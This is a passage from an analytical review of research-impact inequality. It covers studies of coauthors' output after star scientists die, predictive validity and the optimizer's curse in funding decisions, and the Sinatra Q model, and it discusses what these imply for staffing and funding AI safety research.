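| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.28 |

Citations overstate the inequality of impact in the first row and understate it in the others. In the last row, impact is about three times as concentrated as citations, and citations are a very poor way to identify the people responsible for it.

If β is 0.5, citations overstate inequality only if τ is below about 0.75. In that case, a researcher one standard deviation above the median in relevance would do at most about twice as much good as a researcher with median relevance and the same scientific value. The real spread in relevance is probably larger, because opinions on relevance differ so widely, so citations are more likely to understate the inequality of impact than to overstate it.

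That conclusion is less secure if the most-cited work tends to be the least relevant, for example because people cite it for making models more useful. If β and τ are both 1, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of citations and relevance lowers the top 1% share from 16% to 8%, about the same as for citations. The model also assumes that nobody's impact is negative, which critics of the 2017 paper would reject.

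## What happens to a field when a star scientist is lost

Sudden losses of star scientists help show how much their colleagues would have achieved without them. Citation counts can't show this, because a star's coauthors may publish a lot either because she gives them ideas or because good researchers choose to work with one another. When a star dies unexpectedly or is dismissed by a government, the timing has nothing to do with how well her colleagues' work was going, so if their output then changes, the loss is the likely cause.

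A comparison group is still necessary, because a star's death can harm a coauthor's output even when that output rises. Suppose a biologist publishes four papers a year before her star coauthor dies and five a year afterwards. If a similar biologist whose star coauthor lived went from four papers to six over the same years, the first biologist would probably have published one more paper a year had her coauthor lived.

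A field that loses a star scientist loses the papers she would have written. It also loses what her ideas, criticism and training added to other people's work, which economists call spillover, and her influence over what the field studies. Part of that influence may be gatekeeping, or control over who gets grants, jobs and space in journals. If a coauthor publishes less after a star's death, the loss of either spillover or her gatekeeping could explain it, but the consequences for the field differ. The field produces less if he has lost a source of ideas, but total output may hardly change if he has lost a patron who steered grants to him, because the money goes to somebody else.

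Economists have measured these effects in papers, citations and patents, so the evidence is about output and recognition. They studied scientists who were already established when they died or lost their posts, so we can't infer from their results what a field would have looked like if those scientists had never joined it.

### Coauthors

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The stars came from roughly the top 5% of their profession by funding, citations, patents or honours. The 5,267 coauthors all held faculty posts at US medical schools, and nearly all were matched with a similar researcher whose own star coauthor was still alive. The study measured how many papers each coauthor published, giving more weight to papers in highly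 cited journals.

After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 13%. Part of this fall was the loss of papers written with the star. Excluding those, output fell by 5.3%. The fall took three or four years to become statistically clear and did not reverse, so grief is an unlikely explanation. Most of the collaborations had also lapsed long before the death, with an average of nine years since the last joint paper.

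A loss of 5.3% per person is small, but the average star had 47 such coauthors. Together they lost about as much as two and a half of them produced. The average star had published 140 papers and the average coauthor 88, so the spillover may have been as large as the star's own output. (This sum counts some papers twice, because the coauthors also wrote with one another, and it ignores the star's papers being in better journals.)

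Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the reason by comparing coauthors who had different relationships with the star. Their estimates imply the following changes in output:

| Coauthors who ... | Their output | Other coauthors' output |
|---|---|---|
| worked on the topics closest to the star's | −17% | −6% |
| lost one of the most-cited stars | −11% | −3% |
| lost one of the best-funded stars | −9% | −7% |
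| worked at the star's institution | −5% | −9% |
| had trained under the star | −3% | −8% |
| shared only papers on which both were middle authors | +1% | −9% |

The pattern fits a loss of ideas better than a loss of patronage. If the stars had mattered mainly as patrons, their funding should have made more difference than their citations, and people they had trained should have suffered most. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the study made at least a dozen such comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one of twelve would be significant. The most direct test of gatekeeping was whether coauthors lost more when the star had recently sat on a panel that reviews government grants, but only five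 of the 112 stars had, which is too few to rule out a large effect.

If coauthors do worse after a researcher dies, that also doesn't prove the researcher was exceptional. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied American inventors who died early, including those who weren't stars. The surviving co-inventors earned less and patented less for years afterwards, mainly if the two had worked together closely. Ordinary colleagues who have learned to work together are hard to replace too. This difficulty probably explains less of the loss among the life scientists, whose occasional coauthors lost nearly as much as their regular ones.

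### Helpful stars and unhelpful ones

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, asked whether it matters what kind of star a field loses. The study matches each of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 with a similar immunologist who didn't die that year. It counts scientists as productive if they were in the top 5% in any year by both citations and journal-weighted papers. It counts them as helpful if they were ever in the top fifth by how often authors thanked them in the *Journal of Immunology*, which took only three acknowledgments in 1995.

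Coauthors' journal-weighted output fell by 16% after the death of a scientist who was both productive and helpful, compared with the change after the death of someone who was neither. The fall was 14% when the scientist was helpful but not especially productive, and there was no distinguishable change when the scientist was productive but not especially helpful. Coauthors who lost a helpful colleague published about as many papers as before, but in less-cited journals. Advice and criticism made more difference than sharing materials or running tests.

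These estimates reflect differences in the unadjusted averages, which exclude papers written with the dead scientist. Coauthors of the productive and helpful scientists went from 8.3 journal-weighted papers a year before the death to 11.3 afterwards, while the comparison group went from 8.3 to 13.9. Coauthors of the productive but less helpful scientists seem to have done better after the death than their comparison group, going from 8.3 to 12.5 while the comparison group went from 8.0 to 10.5. In a news release from his university, Georgia Tech, Oettl suggested that losing such a colleague may free up coauthors' time.

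That is a guess based on 17 scientists, too few to say much about unhelpful stars. Acknowledgments are also an imperfect measure of help, because authors may thank powerful people out of prudence. Oettl could not always tell sudden deaths from expected ones, although output did not change before the deaths.

Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about ranking people by citations. The helpful but less productive immunologists averaged fewer than half as many citations as the productive but less helpful ones (977 versus 2,106), yet losing them seems to have hurt their coauthors' work much more.

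### Department colleagues and students

In 1933 a Nazi law removed people with a Jewish grandparent, and people the government considered politically unreliable, from public posts. German universities lost between 13% and 18% of their researchers within two years, according to 小野塚 (2012), *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese summary of Fabian Waldinger's research on the dismissals. Those dismissed included several Nobel laureates and had better records than average. Some departments lost more than half their scientists, while others in the same university lost none. Most of the dismissed scientists soon emigrated, and their joint work with people who stayed in Germany almost stopped.

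Waldinger used these differences between departments to measure how much scientists depend on colleagues in their own department. In *Peer effects in science*, he followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared those who remained in badly hit departments with those in departments that had lost few people or none. He found no effect on the output of the scientists who stayed, whether he looked at whole departments or only at people in the same specialism, such as the theoretical physicists in one department. Even losing very distinguished colleagues made no detectable difference to their output.

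The null result is a net effect. Scientists who stayed in a depleted department may have missed their colleagues' advice but gained laboratory space, assistants or a promotion. The result still fits the American evidence, in which coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than coauthors elsewhere. Scientists seem to get their ideas from people who work on the same problems, who are often outside their department. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that professors did depend strongly on the quality of their coauthors.

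That version also reports that the quality of a department's professors was very important for its PhD students. Waldinger attributes this to students not yet having a network outside their university. Unlike an established physicist who loses a colleague, a student who loses a supervisor may know nobody in another city to write to.

The American study seems to contradict this, because people who had trained under a star who died lost no more than other coauthors. But it included former trainees only if they already had faculty posts and were at least five years into their careers. Any student who left science because a supervisor died would be missing from the data.

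In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Departments that lost scientists produced less for decades, while departments that lost buildings recovered fairly quickly. This is compatible with the null result for colleagues, because a department loses the papers its dismissed members would have written. If a department of ten equally productive physicists loses three and can't replace them, its output falls by 30% even if the other seven publish as much as before.

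### Newcomers

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at people who had never coauthored a paper with the lost star. The stars were 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, about two fifths of them suddenly. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, they used a tool in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other papers on the same topic, and counted each set of similar papers as a subfield. This gave them 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 comparable ones whose star was still alive.

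After a star scientist died, their former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield than the comparison group did, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more. The increase grew over time and was largest among the most cited papers. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% of their year by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

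Most of this growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly did not cite the subfield's earlier papers. Azoulay told Undark (*Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, 2019) that the changes were probably gradual shifts in consensus rather than scientific revolutions.

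Stars do not seem to have kept newcomers out by refusing them grants or rejecting their papers, since only three of the 452 had sat on a government grant panel in the five years before their deaths, and only three had edited a journal. After the stars died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 18% in the subfields of the better-funded half, and by about 1% in the others. They rose by 14% where few or none of a prominent star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but not where more had. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and that her allies can sometimes keep them out after she dies.

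These comparisons are only correlations, and several are too imprecise to rely on individually. The best-funded stars may have worked in subfields that were attractive to enter. Taken with the earlier study, though, the comparisons suggest that a star can be both a source of ideas and an obstacle. The star's funding made little difference to coauthors' losses but a large difference to how many outsiders came in.

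### Counting the whole loss

Whether a subfield shrinks after its star dies depends on whose papers are counted. Suppose a subfield produces 100 papers a year, not counting the star's own. At the average rates in the 2019 study, the star's coauthors write 11 of these and other people write 89. After the star's death, the coauthors write about nine and the others about 97. The total rises to about 105, an increase too small to distinguish reliably from no change. If the star's own papers are included, the total falls only if the star wrote more than about five papers a year in that narrow subfield.

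Science as a whole does worse. The 2019 study also found that the newcomers' total output did not rise, because their eight extra papers replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. So the overall loss is everything the star would have written, plus the two papers her coauthors no longer write.

That loss could still be worth it if the newcomers' papers were much more valuable than the ones they gave up. Citations suggest that many of the new papers were good, but no one can judge the value of papers that were never written. The subfields that grew most were also those in which the star's work had been losing momentum, so comparing the newcomers with her last years understates her value over her career. Azoulay and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions from their results.

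### What carries over to AI safety

The finding about students probably matters most for AI safety. Many AI safety researchers are new to the field and have few contacts, and employers already say senior mentors are scarce. Losing a mentor who supervises eight fellows a year may leave a larger gap than losing an equally productive researcher who supervises nobody, because the fellows would have trouble finding another mentor. Oettl's results suggest the same about losing someone who reads drafts and talks colleagues out of bad experiments.

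The finding about newcomers is less likely to carry over to AI safety. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, so when a star dies, there are nearly always people in related areas who can take up the subject. Some AI safety topics, such as AI control, barely appear at the main machine learning conferences. If the leading researcher on a topic that small left, there might be nobody to replace her, and work on it could stop. This risk is much lower for interpretability, the most common safety topic at those conferences.

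A small field with several competing agendas may also gain less from the removal of a dominant figure. In biology, outsiders brought in ideas that the star's circle had not been using. In AI safety, people who disagree with a prominent researcher can often start a rival agenda while she is still there, if somebody will fund it. The main funder's opinion may be a higher barrier to entry than any researcher's reputation. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that gatekeeping can be useful when a field is new, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work.

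Access to equipment is another difference. The 2019 study suggests that where research needs expensive equipment, insiders are more likely to take over from a star because they control access to it. Safety research on the most capable AI models needs the models themselves and a lot of computing power, and companies control both. When a team leader at one of these companies leaves, the company will choose her successor, and outsiders can't take over, however good their ideas are.

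Most departures from AI safety teams are resignations, which are much harder to learn from than deaths. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, left OpenAI in May 2024. He co-led a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI broke up the team at about the same time. If his former teammates published less afterwards, it would be hard to say whether the cause was losing his ideas or losing the team's computing power. He also stayed in the field, joining Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of research.

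A study of AI safety comparable to those in biology would need a list of departures with dates and reasons, to separate people who left because of illness, visa problems or family from those who left because their project was failing. For each departure, it would also need a similar team that kept its leader. It would then need several years of records on the colleagues and mentees of both leaders, including papers, internal reports and changes to how companies train or test their models.

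Even with perfect records, AI safety may have too few departures to measure the loss they cause. The study of 112 deaths estimated the loss to coauthors with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. With ten departures, the same number of coauthors per departure and the same variation in outcomes, the standard error would be more than eight points. A true loss of 8% could not then be distinguished from zero, and only a loss of about 16% or more would be detectable.

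Training programs could produce better evidence sooner. Mentors sometimes withdraw after a program has matched them with fellows, for reasons unrelated to the fellows. Comparing those fellows with others whose mentors stayed would show how much a particular mentor matters to people early in their careers. Programs would have to record withdrawals, the reasons for them and what the fellows were doing several years later. They would also have to pool their data, because any one program will have only a few cases a year.

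## Inequality seen afterwards and inequality that could be predicted

In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize, one ticket wins all the money, though every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Ex post dispersion is how unequal results turn out, and in this lottery it is as large as possible. Ex ante dispersion is how unequal expected results are, given what someone can know beforehand, and in this lottery it is zero. Counts of papers and citations measure ex post dispersion, but a funder or hiring manager can use only ex ante dispersion.

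Daniel and Todd also consider a lottery in which some people buy more tickets than others. The number of tickets then predicts winnings, but expected winnings are only as unequal as ticket purchases. If everyone buys between one and three tickets, nobody's expected winnings are more than three times anybody else's, even though one person will take the whole prize. So a trait can predict success in a very unequal field without making predicted success very unequal.

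### Splitting impact in two

Suppose that the logarithm of researchers' impact follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that an evaluator gives each researcher a score beforehand. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of later impact is the score's predictive validity, ρ. Then

ln(impact) = constant + ρσs + e

where s is the score, in standard deviations from the average, and e is everything the score missed. The predictable part has a standard deviation of ρσ and the unpredictable part has one of σ√(1 − ρ²), so that the two variances add up to σ². Averaging over e multiplies everyone's expected impact by the same factor. Expected impact is therefore log-normal too, but with a spread of ρσ instead of σ.

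The formula for top shares still works with this smaller spread. The fraction p of researchers with the highest scores will produce Φ(ρσ − z) of the total, on average. Each of them can therefore be expected to produce

Φ(ρσ − z) ÷ p

times as much as a researcher picked at random.

If σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, the 1% who turn out to be the best produce Φ(1.5 − 2.33), or about 20%, of the total. The 1% who had the highest scores beforehand produce Φ(0.75 − 2.33), or about 6%, which is still nearly six times what a randomly chosen 1% would be expected to produce. The table shows these shares for other values of ρ, with σ still at 1.5.

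| ρ | Highest-scoring 1% produce | Gain over random choice | Highest-scoring 10% produce | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 3.0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5.8 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 10 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 59% | 5.9 |

In a field of 1,400 people with ρ = 0.5, only about two of the 14 highest scorers would be among the actual top 14. Three or four of the 14 highest scorers would achieve less than the field's average.

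The gain from choosing by score depends only on the product of ρ and σ. If σ is 3 and ρ is 0.25, the top 1% produce 75% of the total. If σ is 0.75 and the evaluator predicts perfectly, so that ρ is 1, the top 1% produce 6%. The gain is the same in both cases, so a very unequal record does not by itself justify a long search for the best candidate.

ρ also depends on who is predicting. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review gave the example of the American presidential election of 2016. If someone could rerun the world a million times from the day before the vote, Donald Trump would presumably win every time, though few forecasters were sure of it. "Luck" in this model means whatever the evaluator doesn't know, and a better-informed evaluator would face less of it.

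### When the simple model fails

The formula works only if scores are as informative about outstanding candidates as about ordinary ones. Some selectors are good at rejecting weak applicants but distrust unusual ones. With σ = 1.5, average impact is 3.1 times the median, so a funder who reliably picks people with twice the median impact but misses every outlier would do worse on average than one who chooses at random.

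The model also gives everyone the same spread of luck. Suppose two researchers have the same median impact, but the spread is 1 for the one with a safe project and 1.5 for the one with a risky project. The risky project then has almost twice the expected impact. A score based only on median impact would be the same for both.

Correlations between scores and impact will be lower in studies that use impact itself instead of its logarithm. With σ = 1.5, a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of impact (ρ = 0.5) has a correlation of only 0.26 with impact itself, because a few very large values dominate the calculation.

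Heavier-tailed luck makes results more unequal, but it need not make expected impact more unequal. If luck multiplies a person's ability and is unrelated to the score, everyone's expected impact is multiplied by the same average luck. σ rises and ρ falls, but their product stays the same, and so does the expected share of the highest scorers. Daniel and Todd give the example of performance that equals intelligence times luck. If intelligence follows a bell curve, so do the predictions, even if luck is log-normal and results are far more unequal.

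Heavy-tailed luck makes the typical result worse than the average. With σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, someone with median luck achieves only 43% of their expected impact, and that percentage falls as luck becomes more unequal. A funder therefore needs to make many grants to have a good chance of getting near the expected impact. If luck follows a power law with α at or below 1, its average is infinite and comparing expected impacts makes no sense.

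If luck adds to ability instead of multiplying it, people's expected impact can be nearly equal even when their abilities differ widely. Suppose ability contributes between 1 and 10 units of impact and luck adds an average of 100 for everyone. The most able person can then expect 110 units and the least able 101.

Cumulative advantage can work in the opposite direction. If the chance of winning a lottery rose with the square of the number of tickets, someone with three tickets would have nine times the chance of someone with one. Similarly, a small early lead that attracts money and colleagues could make predicted success more unequal than the trait that produced the lead. Cumulative advantage could also make a score partly self-fulfilling if funders give more to people who score well.

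Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predicted performance is often heavy-tailed for complex work such as research. In their example, performance is the product of 100 independent factors, half of them measurable. If all the factors vary equally, ρ is 0.71, and with σ = 1.5 the 1% of people who score highest on the measurable factors would produce about 10% of total output. They say their guess relies more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. 80,000 Hours expects future output to be less heavy-tailed than a naive look at past data would suggest.

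Being unsure about ρ is a reason to expect slightly more inequality. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, we would expect the highest-scoring 1% to produce 6.6% of the total, compared with 5.8% if ρ is certainly 0.5.

### Why the best-looking choice disappoints

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one. Suppose a researcher's first project is at the 99th percentile, with 33 times the median impact, and the correlation between the logarithms of the impact of people's first and second projects is 0.5. Her second project will typically have about six times the median impact, which puts it at the 88th percentile. This drop is expected even if her ability and effort stay the same, because her first project did so well partly through luck, and she can't count on having as much again.

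Something similar happens when people choose between options using uncertain estimates. An option may have a high estimate because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, so the option with the highest estimate is likely to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.0, so a funder who attracts more applications should trust the winning estimate less.

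Clear differences between the options reduce the problem, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, instead of 0.22, when the true values are one unit apart. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so a good choice can still come with an inflated estimate.

The proposals a funder considers will also differ in value. Suppose the true values of ten proposals and the errors in the funder's estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the proposal with the highest estimate will appear to be 2.2 units above the mean but will really be 1.1 units above it, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

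The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for proposals of that kind, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. The formula multiplies an estimate's distance from the average by

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of the error)

If all the estimates are equally reliable, this lowers the funder's expectations without changing the ranking. If they are not, the ranking can change. Suppose a speculative proposal has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2, and a well-understood one has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. After the correction, the speculative proposal is worth 0.8 and the other 1.6. (If these figures are logarithms of impact, the speculative proposal gets more credit for its uncertain upside, but the other still wins by 5.5 to 3.3.)

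The history of the paper on the optimizer's curse also bears on luck. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the blogger co-wrote a paper that came out a year after Smith and Winkler's, overlapped with it heavily and used the same kind of correction. The blogger's paper has been cited three times in twenty years. He thinks Smith and Winkler's paper was better, but suspects that his own paper's dull title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", is part of the reason it was cited so rarely.

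### Inventors and start-ups

Hardly anyone rates large numbers of projects beforehand and then finds out what happened to all of them, including the ones they advised against. An exception is the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Canada, whose analysts assess inventions on 37 factors for a small fee. Gordon Cummer, who ran the centre behind the program, described a telephone survey of 1,095 inventors who had used it between 1977 and 1993. Cummer (1998), in *Commercializing Inventions*, reports whether they ever began to sell their inventions:

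| Rating | Inventions | Reached the market | Inventors who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 24 | 25% | 91% |
| B: recommended if further data are good | 45 | 11% | 83% |
| C: recommended, but modest returns likely | 204 | 16% | 79% |
| D: doubtful | 657 | 4% | 49% |
| E: strongly advised to stop | 163 | 2% | 59% |

The recommended inventions were a quarter of the total but accounted for 59% of those that reached the market. The analysts could clearly tell promising inventions from hopeless ones. They were less good at ranking the promising ones, since those with a B did no better than those with a C. Only 24 inventions got an A, so the true success rate for that group could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. (In the discussion of Daniel and Todd's review, one commenter quoted a rate of 55% from another study of the program.)

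Some of the gap also arose because inventors followed the advice. Recommended inventions reached the market 4.4 times as often as the others, but about half of the inventors with poor ratings gave up. If nobody who gave up made a sale, about 20% of those who continued with a recommended invention reached the market, compared with 7.5% of those who continued against advice, a ratio of only 2.7. Even this ratio isn't an accurate measure of how well the ratings predicted success, because inventors who ignored a bad rating may have had good reasons to.

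Reaching the market is a weak measure of value. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Thomas Åstebro, whose study supplied Cummer's figures, examined the financial returns on 1,091 inventions. Of the 75 that reached the market, six returned more than 1,400%, while 60% lost money. Some classes of invention that he could identify beforehand had significantly higher returns. This is evidence that some of the inequality could be predicted, but it doesn't mean that anyone could have picked out the six.

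*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the analysts' forecasts with outcomes for 559 ideas. The analysts ranked the ideas well, but their forecasts were too optimistic overall and too close to 0% or 100%. Åstebro and Koehler think this is because the analysts focused on the details of each idea and neglected how rarely new products succeed. They recommend assigning each rank a probability based on how similar projects have done, which would also correct for the optimizer's curse.

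They also describe a test of 51 experienced venture capitalists by Andrew Zacharakis and Dale Meyer. A simple formula that weighted every factor equally classified 60% of early-stage projects correctly, while the investors averaged between 17% and 40%, depending on the conditions. Only one investor did as well as the formula. So some of what looks like luck may be predictable from information that people already have but use badly.

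Even weak foresight can be valuable when results are unequal enough, as they are among start-ups. According to Daniel and Todd, the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, account for more than two thirds of the total market value. A log-normal distribution with σ of about 3 would produce that share. If an investor's scores for these companies had a ρ of only 0.2, the highest-scoring 10% would still account for 25% of the expected value. That is the same share as with a ρ of 0.4 in a field where σ is 1.5.

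It would be very hard to tell whether the investor had that ability. Someone who picked 20 of the companies at random would have about a one in ten chance of owning one from the top 0.5%, and owning one would make them look highly skilled.

In the discussion of the review, Todd argued that investors can predict a good deal about which start-ups will succeed. He wrote that Y Combinator accepts about 1% of applicants, and that very few of those it rejects go on to raise a first large round of investment. He thought that luck mostly determined results within the best 1% to 5% of start-ups, but that many things predicted which companies got that far. Another commenter replied that the low acceptance rate might only mean that Y Combinator gets many unserious applications. The rejected companies also lacked Y Combinator's money and reputation, so their failure to attract investors is not independent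 evidence that it judged them well.

There is less evidence on how well people can predict the impact of research. The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers could recognise poor papers but could not rank good ones by future citations, much as the Waterloo analysts could not separate B from C. But the reviewers were judging finished papers, while a funder usually has only a plan. No AI safety funder seems to have published its forecasts for a full set of proposals along with their outcomes.

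### Skill or luck among AI safety researchers

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote in an online discussion that he used not to believe in heavy-tailed impact at a gut level. He had put it down to luck that the people who worried about AI early were so much more right than academics about its progress, and that the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Peter Thiel succeeded repeatedly. He now believes such people can be good, not just lucky, and says he had resisted the idea for psychological reasons.

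As a result, Ngo no longer favours recruiting many people in the hope that something good comes of it, and tries to reach only the very best. He also thinks that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately those who joined earliest. Another participant added that none of the people whose work he most admired had needed outreach to get involved.

That observation is weak evidence on its own, because it leaves out everyone who needed no outreach and achieved little. Repeated success is better evidence of skill, but how much better depends on how many people tried. If 10,000 founders each start three companies, and every company has a 5% chance of succeeding, about 72 founders will have at least two successes by luck alone, and about one of them will have three.

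People who give luck more credit point out that much early interest in AI safety spread through friends. One said that about a dozen people who attended his college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in the field, far more than from other colleges at the same university. He took this as a sign that they had caught the interest through social contagion rather than working out the importance of AI risk independently. In a separate debate, a sceptic argued that intelligence follows a bell curve, so it can't explain extreme differences in success, and that people invent stories about talent after getting lucky. His opponent replied that IQ scores follow a bell curve because test designers scale them that way. The sceptic eventually accepted that genetic effects on ability might be log-normal, but still thought luck could be the main cause of extreme success.

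Even if Ngo is right about skill, his strategy for finding it could be wrong. Suppose skill accounts for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of impact, but a recruiter's impressions have a correlation of only 0.4 with skill. Then ρ is √0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.36. With σ = 1.5, the 1% who impress the recruiter most would produce less than 4% of the total impact. One participant largely agreed with Ngo about the inequality but objected that identifying the best people was expensive and error-prone. He thought it was worth spreading good explanations of the problem widely enough for those people to come across one.

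The most direct evidence that could help settle the dispute would be scores that evaluators record before anyone knows the results. A group of training programs could score all their applicants, follow up both those they accepted and those they rejected, and several years later ask judges who haven't seen the scores to rate everyone's work. It would take about 140 people to distinguish a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.3 with reasonable confidence. The judges' ratings would still be a stand-in for impact, and accepted applicants would have had more help than rejected ones.

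To separate skill from cumulative advantage, funders could repeat the Dutch comparison of applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed an early grant, but give both groups similar resources for their next project. If the winners' later lead disappears, their earlier success had helped them mostly by giving them opportunities. Like the Dutch study, this comparison would provide little evidence about the exceptional people Ngo has in mind.

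The claim about early members needs a different test, because people who helped found a field also shaped its idea of good thinking. Ngo himself raised the possibility that founders seem brilliant partly because they know their own framework better than anyone else. Judges from outside the field could compare anonymous arguments by early and recent members on questions that neither group has written about.

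Another participant suggested that people who took AI risk seriously early were also quick to take COVID-19 seriously in February 2020. If they were better than others at forecasting unrelated events, that would be evidence of skill. But the comparison would have to include all their forecasts because, as the same participant acknowledged, someone who predicts disaster often enough will sometimes be right.

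## Early signs of exceptional research careers

Evaluators often judge researchers by their past papers. How well this works depends on how much of a researcher's success carries over from one paper to the next. The best evidence comes from citation records in older sciences, which measure recognition, and from prizes and contests.

### The best paper can come at any time

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received from other papers in these journals within ten years, then noted where each physicist's most-cited paper came in the sequence of all their papers.

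A physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For a physicist with 50 papers, the first and the last each have a 1 in 50 chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in their first 20 years, but only because of how many papers they write at each stage. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each physicist's own papers, the timing of the top papers stayed about the same. Physicists' papers didn't become more cited in the lead-up to their top paper, and the papers after it weren't cited more than the ones before it.

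### Q and luck

If every paper were a ticket in the same lottery, physicists would differ only in how many tickets they had. Sinatra and colleagues rejected this explanation because physicists with a very highly cited paper also tend to have well-cited other papers. They proposed instead that

citations to a paper = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which is drawn at random for each paper from the same distribution for every researcher. Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. Both are log-normal, with σ of about 0.96 for p and 0.46 for Q.

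These two numbers imply that Q accounts for only 18% of the variance between papers in the logarithm of citations, and luck accounts for the rest. A physicist at the 99th percentile has 2.9 times the median Q, and the top 1% have about 3% of the total Q, similar to the share of output from the top 1% of mail carriers in Daniel and Todd's table. Total citations are more unequal because physicists also differ in how many papers they write, and those with a high Q tend to write somewhat more. The top 1% therefore get about 7% of all citations, close to the figure for long-career scientists in the same table.

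Suppose Sofia has a Q of 5 and Jonas has a Q of 2.5, which is about the median. The median project has a p of 2.5, so a typical paper gets 12 or 13 citations if Sofia writes it and 6 if Jonas does. A lucky project with a p of 20 would get Jonas 50 citations and Sofia 100. If they write one paper each, Jonas's has a 31% chance of getting more citations.

An evaluator sees only the citations and has to work backwards. For a long record, the estimate is

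Q = exp(average of ln(citations) − 0.92)

where 0.92 is the average of ln(p). Suppose Sofia's first four papers get 8, 10, 12 and 20 citations, and Jonas's get 2, 5, 6 and 80. Jonas has the higher average, 23 to 12.5, but the formula gives Sofia a Q of 4.7 and Jonas one of 3.3. (Sinatra and colleagues correct the formula for short records, but I'll keep the simple version here.) Taking logarithms stops one hit from dominating the estimate.

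This would be a mistake if some researchers mostly fail but occasionally succeed on a huge scale. The model rules such people out by giving everyone the same spread of luck. Sinatra and colleagues support this assumption by showing that citation distributions nearly coincide once they divide each paper's citations by its author's Q. But for most of this comparison they pooled physicists with the same Q, which could hide differences in spread between individuals.

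### How many papers it takes

The two variances also determine how reliable an estimate of Q is. The last column of this table is for a researcher whose papers have so far received five times the typical number of citations. It corrects for luck in the same way as the remedy for the optimizer's curse.

| Papers so far | Correlation of estimated with true Q (as logarithms) | Best guess at Q ÷ median Q |
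|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 3.7 |

Sinatra and colleagues estimate that the error in Q is below 10% after 20 papers, but the ordinary standard error, calculated from their variances, is still over 20%.

They tested the model's forecasts on physicists with at least 100 papers. They used each physicist's first 20 papers to forecast their h-index after 40 papers. A researcher with an h-index of 15 has 15 papers with at least 15 citations each. The true value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the physicists. If the errors followed a bell curve, it would do so for about 95%. So careers are less predictable than the model implies, even though the first 20 papers count towards both the forecast and the result.

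Ranking scientists by Q identified Nobel laureates more accurately than ranking them by number of papers, total citations or h-index. Q also seemed stable over a career. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce.

In Sinatra and colleagues' model, doubling the number of papers raises the citations of a physicist's most-cited paper by about a fifth, whether the physicist has a low or a high Q. They calculate that a physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs about 100 papers to get one with 30 citations, and that writing twice as many adds only seven citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 would gain more than 50, but from a base of 250. Sinatra and colleagues come close to concluding that writing more papers is pointless for people with a low Q, but the model does not support that conclusion.

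### What Q might measure

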